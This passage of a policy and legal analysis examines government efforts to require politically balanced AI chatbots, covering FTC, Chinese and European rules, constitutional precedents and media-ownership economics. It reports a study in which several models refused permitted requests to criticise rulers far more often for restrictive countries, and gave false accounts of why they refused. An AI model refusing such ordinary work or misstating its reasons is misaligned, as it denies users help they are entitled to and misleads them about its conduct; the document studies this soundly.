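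In its comment, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the disclosure standard, which requires companies to say enough to "shift consumer expectations," is open-ended and would leave the FTC to decide whether any particular notice was good enough (ACLU, 2026). This is a serious problem for the rule, because its main attraction is that companies are safe if they disclose.

The ACLU and the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also disputed that correcting for discrimination makes a model less accurate. The ACLU's example is a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that would make the recommendations more accurate. Some other corrections might not, and the FTC could reasonably want companies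 to disclose those. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress asked the FTC to make clear that companies could still work to prevent discrimination.

The most common worry, on both left and right, was that this administration or a later one would use the rule to impose its own politics. The Cato Institute imagined a company whose model emphasises biological sex facing a future FTC that considers views affirming gender identity more accurate. Cato expected companies to follow "the administration of the day". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes an earlier overreach in 1978, when the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. Congress then cut back the agency's powers.

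The FTC's choice of examples supports this worry. CyberScoop found that the proposal mentions Anthropic in more than half a dozen footnotes, many of them presented as examples of ideological bias. Elon Musk has publicly admitted intervening when Grok's answers displeased him, and xAI advertises Grok as truth-seeking, so Grok is an obvious test of the FTC's theory. But the proposal mentions Grok only for that advertising. Bailey also had not written to xAI when Platformer reported on his letters.

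The proposal could work in an extreme case, such as a leaked instruction to make one party look bad. The FTC would then have proof of intent and wouldn't need to measure balance. Without such a document, it would have to infer intent from the model's answers, which would raise the same measurement problems as a balance mandate.

### China's rules

Since August 2023, rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, have required AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". The rules also ban outputs that incite people to overturn the socialist system or that harm the nation's image.

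*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) collects reports of how developers comply. Companies filter training text with lists of forbidden keywords. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reportedly makes each provider prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether the model gives safe answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has been building a "mainstream values corpus" for training models.

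This system doesn't require balance, so it avoids the measurement problems of a balance rule and is much easier to enforce. The CAC can check whether a model refuses what it should refuse without deciding whether its answers are fair to both sides.

The audits that Ball and Hackemann cite found that DeepSeek's models and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to discuss sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and promoted the Chinese Communist Party's positions on Taiwan and on relations with the United States.

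No American agency issues a list of questions that chatbots must refuse, and a US company can challenge an official in court. Still, Cato predicts that a ban on undisclosed ideology would turn into a preference for the government's own ideology, which would be a step in China's direction. Ball and Hackemann recommend competition among many models as one safeguard. China's market suggests that competition is not enough by itself, since DeepSeek and Baidu are rivals but both have to follow the same rules on politics.

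### How legal risk changes a model's answers

A developer that fears legal trouble can make its model refuse, hedge or defer to officials. In response to the question behind Bailey's letters, a model could refuse to rank the presidents. It could hedge by describing each president's record without ranking them, which may well be a better answer. Or it could defer by moving Trump up the list, since the official who complained evidently thought he belonged higher.

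A company can make such changes quickly. Ball and Hackemann rate controls applied while a model is running, such as system prompts and filters, as cheap and easy to modify but shallow. Post-training costs more, but its effect lasts longer.

A simple rule shows when a cautious company would let its model answer:

b > p × c

Here b is what the company gains from the answer, p is the probability that the answer leads to a complaint, and c is what the complaint would cost. Suppose a company earns a tenth of a cent from each additional political answer its free chatbot gives, through advertising or possible later subscriptions, and a complaint costs $20,000, roughly what KREM-TV spent on lawyers in the 1970s. Answering is worthwhile only if fewer than one answer in 20 million leads to a complaint ($0.001 ÷ $20,000). A legal research service that earned a dollar from the same answer would break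 even at one complaint per 20,000 answers.

A vague answer can be more profitable than a direct answer or a refusal. If a direct answer is worth 0.1 cents to the company but draws a complaint once in 10 million times, at an expected legal cost of 0.2 cents, the company loses 0.1 cents on each one. If a vaguer answer is worth 0.08 cents but draws a complaint once in 40 million times, its expected legal cost is 0.05 cents, and the company gains 0.03 cents. A refusal gains nothing, so the company would choose the vague answer even if most users preferred the direct one.

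In this calculation, the company counts the user's benefit only if it can earn something from it. A voter may gain a lot from understanding a ballot measure, but the chatbot's owner still earns only a tenth of a cent. Legal risk can therefore lead companies to withhold answers whose benefit to the public far outweighs the complaints they cause.

If people can also complain about refusals, the company should answer when b > (p − r) × c, where r is the probability that a refusal leads to a complaint. If answers and refusals are equally likely to lead to complaints, the law gives the company no reason to refuse. But the two principles in the federal order do not mention refusals.

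Real companies set policies for whole subjects instead of making this calculation for each answer, so a rule meant to prevent one risky answer about a president may remove thousands of harmless ones. They also have cheaper ways to respond than changing the model. The law firm Steptoe advised companies to check that their public claims about accuracy match what their models are designed to do, and to document their decisions about steering. A company that follows this advice might change its paperwork without changing its model's answers.

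So far there is little direct evidence that US pressure has made models more timid. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their political bias tests in the months after the July 2025 order, but they also had commercial reasons to do so. Refusals on Anthropic's test fell between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is evidence against a general shift toward refusing political questions, at least at Anthropic, but refusal rates don't measure hedging or deference.

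### A test of criticism of rulers

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether models are more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board, a group of independent experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

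In March 2026 the researchers sent seven types of request to ten models from six companies. Two types asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a government, and two involved violence. The researchers made each request five times for each of four targets in each place, such as the head of state or the ruling party. Technical failures reduced the number of answers from a possible 14,000 to 13,524. The researchers wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, and most of the servers were in the United States, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the user.

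On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, though rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
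| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored high on Anthropic's even-handedness test, but when the researchers asked it for flyers against rulers, it always wrote them against Donald Trump and King Charles and never against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. A test built around American party politics would miss this, because a model can treat American liberals and conservatives alike and still be very uneven about foreign governments.

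The models' explanations were often false. When Claude declined to write a flyer against the Turkish president, it once said that its rule applied to any political figure "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the king of Thailand and cited the laws against insulting him, although nothing suggested that the user was in Thailand. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable, so this answer doesn't prove that Google told Gemini to follow Thai law, even though it looks like deference to a foreign government.

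For opinions, by contrast, models declined to answer 41% of the time for both groups of places. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones, often because protesting would be dangerous. This is sensible advice for someone in Riyadh, but it may discourage someone in Brisbane who could protest safely.

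### Legal pressure and other causes of refusal

The Oversight Board could not determine why the models behaved as they did, and several of its results are hard to explain by developers' fear of the law. Google faces the same legal risks with both Gemini models, yet one refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against him that the researchers requested. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, but requests about it were refused at the fifth-highest rate of the ten places, above the rate for one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places.

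Training data may also affect a model's political answers. A May 2026 study in *Nature*, described in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), compared chatbots' answers in different languages. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that people generally don't consider it one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots, but state control of the press had shaped the Chinese text that the model learned from. A government can therefore affect a foreign model without threatening its developer.

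This explanation works less well for the Oversight Board's results, because all its requests were in English. English-language reporting on Saudi Arabia and China contains plenty of criticism, but it also often describes criticizing those governments as dangerous, and a model might learn to associate criticizing them with danger.

Caution about physical harm could produce the same pattern even if the company faced no legal threat. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get someone arrested. A model trained to protect users from danger might refuse a request about Thailand and accept the same request about Britain. The refusal would still be a mistake if the user were in Australia.

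Some refusals result from product design. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were especially likely to decline to give political opinions, whatever the country, while Grok, Llama and the DeepSeek models almost never declined. The Board thinks developers' choices probably explain most of this difference. Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write critical flyers, which suggests that its developer wanted to keep it from taking sides and was not afraid of offending rulers.

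Legal pressure is easiest to establish for DeepSeek, because China's rules require political refusals. Even so, its models refused less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Board's test. The researchers accessed the models through American cloud services, so the results don't cover any filters DeepSeek may add to its own app. The refusal rates also combine five countries, so they may understate how strongly the models protect China's leaders.

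To show that a law or threat had chilled a Western model's answers, researchers would need to compare them before and after, ideally alongside those of a similar model whose developer was not a target. Bailey's letters allowed such a comparison because he wrote to four companies but not to xAI. Researchers could have asked all five companies' chatbots the same questions about Trump before and after July 2025 and checked whether answers changed only for the four companies that received letters. Developers update their models often, so researchers would have to make the comparison quickly or use saved versions of the models and their system prompts.

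## Constitutional limits on requiring balanced AI outputs

If Congress required every chatbot to answer political questions even-handedly, developers could challenge the law under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such a duty for AI. It has considered related duties for broadcasters, newspapers, cable companies and social media platforms, but it has upheld a duty to present opposing views only for broadcasters.

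### From the airwaves to social media

In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's order that a Pennsylvania radio station give Fred Cook free time to answer Billy James Hargis. The broadcasters argued that nobody can make a speaker give equal weight to an opponent's views. The Court replied that radio is different because signals on the same frequency interfere with each other. If 100 people want licences and only ten frequencies exist, the government has to refuse 90 people. Those who get licences have no greater constitutional right to them than those who are refused, so the government may require licence holders to share their frequencies and to present views that would otherwise go unheard. The Court said that in broadcasting, the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of the station.

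The Court said the case would have raised more serious problems if the FCC had stopped a station from airing its own opinions, censored a programme or let the government's view dominate the airwaves.

Five years later, in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that imposed a similar duty on newspapers. The 1913 law entitled candidates to answer a newspaper's attacks free of charge and in an equally conspicuous place, and it made refusal a crime. The case arose when the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, the head of a Florida teachers' association who was running for the state legislature, and declined to print his replies.

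Tornillo's side argued that newspapers had become too powerful, that effective competition existed in only 4% of large cities, and that starting a new paper was almost impossible. Chief Justice Burger described these claims at length and did not dispute them, but he held that they could not justify forcing papers to print replies. He reasoned that an order to print something is a command about content, just as a ban is. Replies also cost money and take up space, and editors might avoid controversy to escape the duty to print them. Burger added that the law would fail even if replies cost nothing and displaced nothing, because the government may not take over an editor's choices. That point matters for AI because a chatbot can add a paragraph for the other side at almost no cost.

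The two rulings are hard to reconcile. In 1969 the Court called the danger of self-censorship speculative, but in 1974, with no better evidence, it treated much the same danger as inescapable. The *Tornillo* opinion never mentions *Red Lion*. The clearest difference between the cases is that a broadcaster needs a government licence that other people cannot have, while anyone with enough money may print a newspaper.

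In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to extend the broadcasting exception to cable television. The case concerned a 1992 law that made many cable systems reserve up to a third of their channels for local broadcast stations. The government argued that the Court should judge this law as leniently as it judged broadcasting rules because the cable market wasn't working properly. The Court said that the exception rested on the physical limits of the airwaves, and that economic problems in an industry were not enough to justify it.

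Still, the Court applied a more forgiving test to the cable law because the duty it imposed depended on how a station sent out its signal, not on the station's opinions. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A cable operator also controlled the wire into a subscriber's home and could cut off a rival channel, whereas even a monopoly newspaper cannot stop its readers from buying a magazine. The Court sent the case back for more evidence, then upheld the law 5–4 in 1997, a decision that Just Security calls exceptional.

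*Turner* would provide little support for a balance mandate for AI, because nobody could enforce one without judging what a model had written. It would provide more support for a rule requiring a dominant phone maker to offer its customers several companies' chatbots.

The Court came closest to this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on social media. Texas had barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views in them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices sent both cases back because neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan, applying the First Amendment to the platforms' main feeds, wrote for the majority that a company that selects and arranges other people's posts creates an expressive product, much as a newspaper editor does. A state therefore may not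 change the selection because it wants a different mix.

*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a filing by a technology policy think tank, recounts that Texas openly wanted to correct feeds it thought were skewed against conservatives. Justice Kagan answered that it was not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". She agreed that states may want the public to have access to many views, in a passage quoted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *NetChoice and the "Informational Interest"*. But she said the First Amendment serves this aim by keeping the government from tilting the debate.

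Congress would probably struggle to explain the purpose of a balance mandate without giving the reason Kagan rejected. A defender could point out that *Moody* didn't finally decide whether either law was valid. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, called the majority's discussion of the feeds non-binding, but lower courts are unlikely to ignore it.

### Scarce chips and scarce frequencies

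Supporters of a mandate could argue that leading AI models are scarce too, because few companies can afford to train one and a chip in one company's data centre is unavailable to its rivals.

The Court accepted in *Tornillo* that entering the newspaper market was almost impossible, but it still protected the newspaper. In *Turner* it refused to treat market failure as equivalent to spectrum scarcity, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) it declined to extend the broadcasting exception to the internet. A chip shortage differs from spectrum scarcity because manufacturers can respond to higher prices by making more chips, while two stations on one frequency interfere with each other however much they pay. *Red Lion* also starts from government licensing, with the example of 100 applicants for 10 frequencies, 90 of whom must be refused. The government has not refused would-be developers permission to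 train a model.

Critics also attack the exception within broadcasting. Turley (2021), in *The Fairness Doctrine Is Bad News*, argues that scarcity is no longer a convincing reason for it when people have so many outlets. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Should Overturn the Fairness Doctrine* (2025) calls for the Court to stop letting the government require broadcasters to air opposing views. The Court has not overruled *Red Lion*, but judges have little reason to extend such a widely criticised precedent to a new industry.

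Licensing could strengthen the argument for requiring balance from AI models. If Congress decided for safety reasons that only five companies could train the most powerful models, the government would be excluding speakers, as it does in broadcasting, and might ask the five to carry other people's views in return. *Fairness Doctrine Part II* (2007), a post on a constitutional law blog, proposes that conditions on broadcast licences must not favour a viewpoint and must be reasonably connected to the government's purpose in choosing a licensing system. A balance mandate might still fail this test, because political balance has no obvious connection to a licence meant to prevent biological attacks.

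### Whether AI answers are speech, and whose

*Moody* protected choices that people had made about what to publish. An AI developer doesn't choose the sentences its model writes and often cannot predict them, so a court could doubt that those sentences are the developer's speech. In his *Moody* opinion, which Littlejohn quotes in *Chatbots in court*, Alito noted that even programmers "don't really understand" why their models decide as they do, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones.

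Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), reply that developers express themselves through the design of a model. They argue that human choices shape the model at every stage of development. They also point to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011 even though what appears on the screen depends on the player.

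Search engines offer another precedent. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, cites a 2014 case in which a federal court in New York protected the Chinese company Baidu against a claim that it had censored pro-democracy material in its search results. If American courts give chatbots the same protection, developers would have a right to make them either fair or slanted.

Other lawyers start with the user's right to receive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* relies on a 1965 case about foreign political mail, in which the Supreme Court upheld the recipients' rights without deciding whether the foreign governments that sent the mail had any. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, an industry group, gave the example of Aristotle, whom Americans have a right to read even though he has no First Amendment rights himself.

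However, the user's right can support either policy. In *Red Lion*, the public's right to hear varied ideas justified making stations carry them. Barthold argues that the listener's right bars the government from changing what a willing source provides. A user who wants a socialist chatbot would benefit from Barthold's version, because a strict balance mandate could take that chatbot away.

The remaining possibility is that an AI answer is nobody's speech. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, lawyers in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies supported this view by citing an appeals court's decision that a talking cat, being non-human, had no right to free speech. That reasoning rules out a free speech claim by the chatbot itself, but not one by its maker or users.

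Megan Garcia brought the suit after her teenage son, who had been using one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage of the case, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, WUFT (2025) reported. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defence in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, and a victim's widow is contesting that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

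A case about Colorado's AI law is closer to the dispute over balance. xAI argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state's views on fairness and race (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). On 27 April 2026 a judge barred Colorado from penalising violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling (NTD, *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law*, 2026). The order did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

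Courts also disagree about how far to take *Moody*. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose denied motions from several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the ruling for protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. A judge who applied that distinction to chatbots might protect refusals more than answers, giving developers another reason to have their models refuse.

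Lyons (2026) concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. That seems right for political answers. In a suit over a death, a court may allow a claim that a company was careless with a dangerous product without letting the government choose the product's politics. A balance mandate, by contrast, regulates answers because of their political content. If such answers had no protection, Congress could require balance almost as easily as it requires seat belts, and it could just as easily require chatbots to support the president.

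### Regulation, purchases and promises

A direct mandate would probably face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Even if a judge accepted that protecting voters from slanted AI was a compelling interest, developers would propose less restrictive remedies. In *Moody*, Kagan named competition law as a legitimate way to give citizens access to many sources.

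The government has more freedom when it buys a model, because an agency does not censor a developer by choosing a neutral assistant for its own staff. The three digital-rights groups oppose the FTC's plan to police AI accuracy in the private market, but they accept that the federal purchasing order may well be lawful for models the government obtains.

The Supreme Court set a limit on this freedom in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. An agency that refused to buy from a company until it also changed its public chatbot would face the same objection. If a company sells everyone the same model, it is harder to separate conditions on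 the government's purchase from control over what the company offers the public.

To show deception, ICLE explains, the FTC must identify a claim, omission or practice that would mislead a reasonable consumer about something likely to affect their choice. The major developers promise less than their critics imply. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and under Grok's terms users should not rely on its outputs as truth. Such warnings can matter in court. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the accusation had seen warnings about errors and soon found that it was false, the ABA Journal reported.

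The FTC has also declined to judge political balance. In 2004 it received a petition claiming that Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. The agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, replied that it could not evaluate the petition without evaluating the news itself, according to Szóka and colleagues. They contrast this with a case about a diabetes book, in which a court would not assess the book's medical theories but found two misleading claims in its advertising.

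On that reasoning, the FTC could probably act against a developer that advertised a score of 99% on a named bias test after scoring 80%. It would have far more trouble acting against one that called its model "truth-seeking". Deception law can hold a company to its claims about balance, but it cannot require the company to promise balance. The Supreme Court has also let governments require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising, which might cover a developer's test scores. A label reading "this model leans left" would be neither plainly factual nor uncontroversial.

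### Volokh's comparison with the Fairness Doctrine

A mandate could be a mistake even if courts upheld it, for reasons the law professor Eugene Volokh gives in *"Viewpoint Diversity" Requirements as a New Fairness Doctrine*, published by Reason. He writes about conditions that the federal government has tried to attach to university funding, but much of his argument also applies to AI.

Volokh distinguishes viewpoint neutrality from viewpoint diversity. A neutrality rule, such as the equal-time rule for candidates, forbids treating people differently because of their opinions. A diversity rule requires including a range of opinions, so an official has to decide which ones belong. Volokh thinks neutrality rules are probably constitutional, whatever their merits.

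Volokh sees the Fairness Doctrine as the most prominent earlier diversity rule. It tended to chill unorthodox views, protected mainstream opinions better than unusual ones, and helped officials pressure broadcasters. He expects the university conditions to have the same faults. A balance mandate for AI could easily share them, especially if it counted only the largest clusters of opinion.

The best reply uses Volokh's own distinction between diversity and neutrality rules, since he observes that governments have turned to diversity rules especially where neutrality would be infeasible. A television station could not give everyone airtime, so someone had to select the speakers, but a chatbot can write a speech for anyone who asks. A law could therefore require it to help a socialist and a libertarian equally well, as telegraph companies had to serve all their customers. Refusing only one of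 them would break the rule, and unpopular opinions would get the same help as popular ones. Officials would not need a list of acceptable views.

This answers much of Volokh's objection to mandates, but such a law, like the tests that use mirrored requests, would miss a slant in answers to plain questions, which may reach more people than a slant in speeches. The constitutional problem also remains. Texas had framed its social media law as a ban on viewpoint discrimination, and Kagan's majority still treated it as an attempt to rebalance private speech. An equal-service duty is also harder to defend for AI than for telegraph companies, because a chatbot composes the speech, while a telegraph company only transmitted its customers' words.

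### Europe's duty to secure pluralism

A European government can violate the right to freedom of expression by doing too little to protect media pluralism. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects that right, as sometimes requiring states to act. In *Informationsverein Lentia v. Austria* (1993), the court described the state as the ultimate guarantor of pluralism and ruled against Austria's public monopoly on broadcasting.

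*Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012) made the duty more concrete. A company won a national television licence in 1999 but could not broadcast until 2009, because the authorities gave it no frequencies while established channels kept theirs. The court held that Italy had failed to maintain a legal framework that secured effective pluralism, and awarded the company €10 million.

In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Moldovan law that required balanced news. The regulator had repeatedly penalised the television channel NIT for favouring the Communist Party, then in opposition, and revoked the channel's licence in 2012. The court found no violation of Article 10. It accepted that real variety across channels can make up for one channel's lack of internal pluralism, but said that having several channels is not enough by itself. If the court ever extended this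 reasoning to chatbots, a government that relied on market pluralism for AI would need competing models that gave different answers.

The court has not taken that step. It has justified stricter rules for television partly by the medium's immediate and powerful effect on audiences, and a government could cite the persuasion experiments to argue that chatbots have a comparable effect. The government would still have to show that a mandate was necessary and proportionate. It might also be able to meet its duty through structural rules, including those in the European Media Freedom Act, without regulating model outputs.

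## What ownership limits and other structural media rules achieved

Ownership limits rest on the theory that outlets with separate owners tend to express separate views. The best-known statement of this theory is in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), an antitrust case. The newspapers that jointly owned the Associated Press, a news agency, could use its bylaws to make it hard for a local rival to join. The Supreme Court ruled against the bylaws. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment assumes the public benefits from the widest possible spread of information from "diverse and antagonistic sources", and that it doesn't protect agreements to keep others from publishing.

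The FCC built decades of policy on the assumption that separate owners disagree, though the case did not show that they do. Terry (2012), in *The Use of Social Science Evidence by the Federal Communications Commission*, examined 1,039 of the agency's ownership decisions and found very little evidence for its belief that each owner represents one viewpoint. That belief can fail because rival owners may offer the same material to compete for the same audience, or because a single owner may offer several viewpoints to reach several audiences.

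### The American rules and which of them survive

The FCC first limited national television ownership in 1941, to three stations per owner. According to the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the order that repealed the national limit, the agency raised the number to five in 1944, seven in 1954 and twelve in 1984. In 1985 it also limited each owner's reach to 25% of the country's television households. Congress dropped the station limit in 1996 and raised the household limit to 35%. The FCC raised it to 45% in 2003, and Congress cut it to 39% the next year. The FCC counted only half the households reached by stations on UHF channels, so an owner could reach up to 78% of the country's television households.

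National radio limits also rose, to 20 AM and 20 FM stations per owner in 1994, before Congress abolished them in 1996. Terry reports that the number of radio owners fell by 35% over the next seven years, mainly through mergers, and that Clear Channel at one point owned more than 1,300 stations.

In 1975 the FCC banned new combinations of a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. It let most existing combinations continue but ordered 16 to break up. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in 1978, although the evidence that common ownership reduced the variety of views was inconclusive. The justices accepted the FCC's judgement that it was unrealistic to expect a newspaper and a station with the same owner to differ as much as two rivals would.

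The FCC also tried to widen the range of owners. From 1978 it gave tax relief to people who sold stations to minority buyers, and it let owners who were about to lose a licence sell to a minority-controlled company at a discount. It also gave minority applicants an advantage when several applicants competed for a licence. The Supreme Court upheld two of these preferences by 5–4 in 1990, reasoning that minority owners would add to the variety of programmes. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit struck down a similar preference for women because it found too little evidence that women who owned stations broadcast different programmes. In 1995 the Supreme Court adopted a much stricter test for federal racial preferences, and Congress ended the tax relief.

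| Rule | Limit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National radio limit | 20 AM and 20 FM stations | Ended in 1996 |
| National television limit | 39% of households | Ends on 11 January 2027 unless a court intervenes |
| Local radio limit | Eight stations in the largest markets, five in the smallest | In force, but the FCC votes on loosening it on 17 December |
| Local television limit | Two stations in a market | In force, with waivers, and part of the same vote |
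| Newspaper-broadcast ban | No new combinations in one community | Ended |
| Dual network rule | No merger among ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC | In force, and the FCC's draft keeps it |
| Minority preferences | Tax relief and licensing advantages | Main preferences ended in the 1990s |

The FCC voted 2–1 in August 2026 to repeal the national television limit. It argued that the media market had changed and that networks can now reach viewers directly online. Broadcasters do have more competition than they used to. Goodman notes that the share of television viewers watching stations of the three old networks fell from 44% in 1995 to 23.5% in 2006. But more channels and websites do not necessarily mean more reporting, and Terry points out that much of the information online originally came from newspapers and broadcasters.

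The FCC's power to repeal the limit is also disputed. Gomez (2026) argues in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, that only Congress can change it. Congress chose the 39% figure in direct response to the FCC's own increase and excluded it from the agency's regular reviews. The majority replies that Congress only told the agency to "modify its rules", and that a power to modify a rule includes the power to change it again. Jacobson (2026) reports in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* that opponents have challenged the repeal in the Ninth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit and asked for a stay.

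The December vote would turn the local limits into baselines that an owner could exceed by showing a benefit to the public. It would also remove the separate limits on AM and FM stations, and the National Association of Black Owned Broadcasters warns that this could reduce minority ownership. Keys (2026), in *FCC to eliminate radio station ownership rules in December*, expects the vote to pass along party lines.

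### When one owner offers more variety than several

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner showed that competing radio stations can produce less variety than a monopoly. Suppose a town has 1,000 listeners, of whom 800 want only programme A, 150 want only B and 50 want only C. Stations that broadcast the same programme split its audience equally, and each station wants as many listeners as possible.

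| Station entering the market | Its audience with A | Its audience with B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 150 | A |
| Second | 400 | 150 | A |
| Third | 267 | 150 | A |
| Fourth | 200 | 150 | A |
| Fifth | 160 | 150 | A |
| Sixth | 133 | 150 | B |

With five stations on the air, 200 people still have nothing they want to hear. The 50 who want C get nothing until there are at least 18 stations, because until then each new station would attract more listeners with A or B. A single owner of three channels would offer A, B and C and reach all 1,000 listeners, because broadcasting A on all three would bring in the same 800 as broadcasting it once.

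The result depends heavily on the assumption that listeners refuse to accept a second choice. Jack Beebe showed in 1977 that a monopolist may offer fewer channels if listeners will accept one. If the people who prefer B and C would listen to A when nothing better was on, the monopolist could reach the whole town with one channel and would have no reason to pay for the others. Even if C's audience listens to nothing else, the monopolist will drop C if running a channel costs as much as 60 listeners bring in.

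Steiner also assumed that the owner cares only about the size of the audience. That is reasonable for a choice between jazz and country music, but less so for politics. If A, B and C were conservative, liberal and socialist commentary, an owner with strong views might refuse to broadcast one of them, however large its audience. An owner who offered all three could still withdraw two of them before an election, which no single owner among six competitors could do. Steiner's model is a good argument against measuring variety by counting owners, but it is little help in judging the danger that ownership limits are mainly meant to prevent.

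### What happened when ownership changed

The radio mergers that followed the 1996 law gave economists a chance to test Steiner's idea. In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, Berry and Waldfogel (2001) compared 243 American radio markets in 1993 and 1997. The law let owners add more stations in large markets than in small ones, so the economists could separate the effect of mergers from changes that affected radio everywhere. They found that mergers reduced the number of new stations but increased the number of formats relative to the number of stations. They also found some evidence that the total number of formats rose.

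Companies with several stations in one market tended to give them similar but not identical formats. Berry and Waldfogel concluded that owners were filling gaps to keep new competitors out. Later work on music radio by Andrew Sweeting (2010) casts some doubt on the gain in variety. Merged companies made their own stations less like each other but more like their rivals' stations, and variety across the market did not increase.

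Formats are also a poor measure of political variety, as they were in Hazlett and Sosa's study of the Fairness Doctrine. When a Spanish-language music station replaces a town's second rock station, the town gains a format but perhaps no political viewpoint. It may lose one if the merged company also closes a newsroom. Terry reports that the FCC cited format changes as a benefit of consolidation, while other assessments found that viewpoint variety was falling.

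Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) studied political content directly in *What Drives Media Slant?* They identified phrases that one party's members of Congress used much more often than the other's in 2005, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. They then measured how often 433 daily newspapers used each party's phrases and compared the results with the politics of the places where the papers sold.

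Newspapers in conservative areas sounded more like Republicans, and those in liberal areas more like Democrats. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained far less. After accounting for location, two papers in the same chain were not noticeably more alike than two papers with different owners. This is evidence against the idea that each owner adds a viewpoint, although the method would not detect an owner who kept an embarrassing story out of the paper.

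David Pritchard reached a compatible result in a 2002 study for the FCC. He compared how newspapers and television stations with the same owner in the same area covered the last two weeks of the 2000 presidential campaign. In five of the ten pairs he studied, the newspaper and the station leaned noticeably differently, so common ownership did not force both outlets to take the same side. But the study covered only ten pairs over two weeks, and one company, Tribune, owned several of them, so it cannot show that common ownership made no difference.

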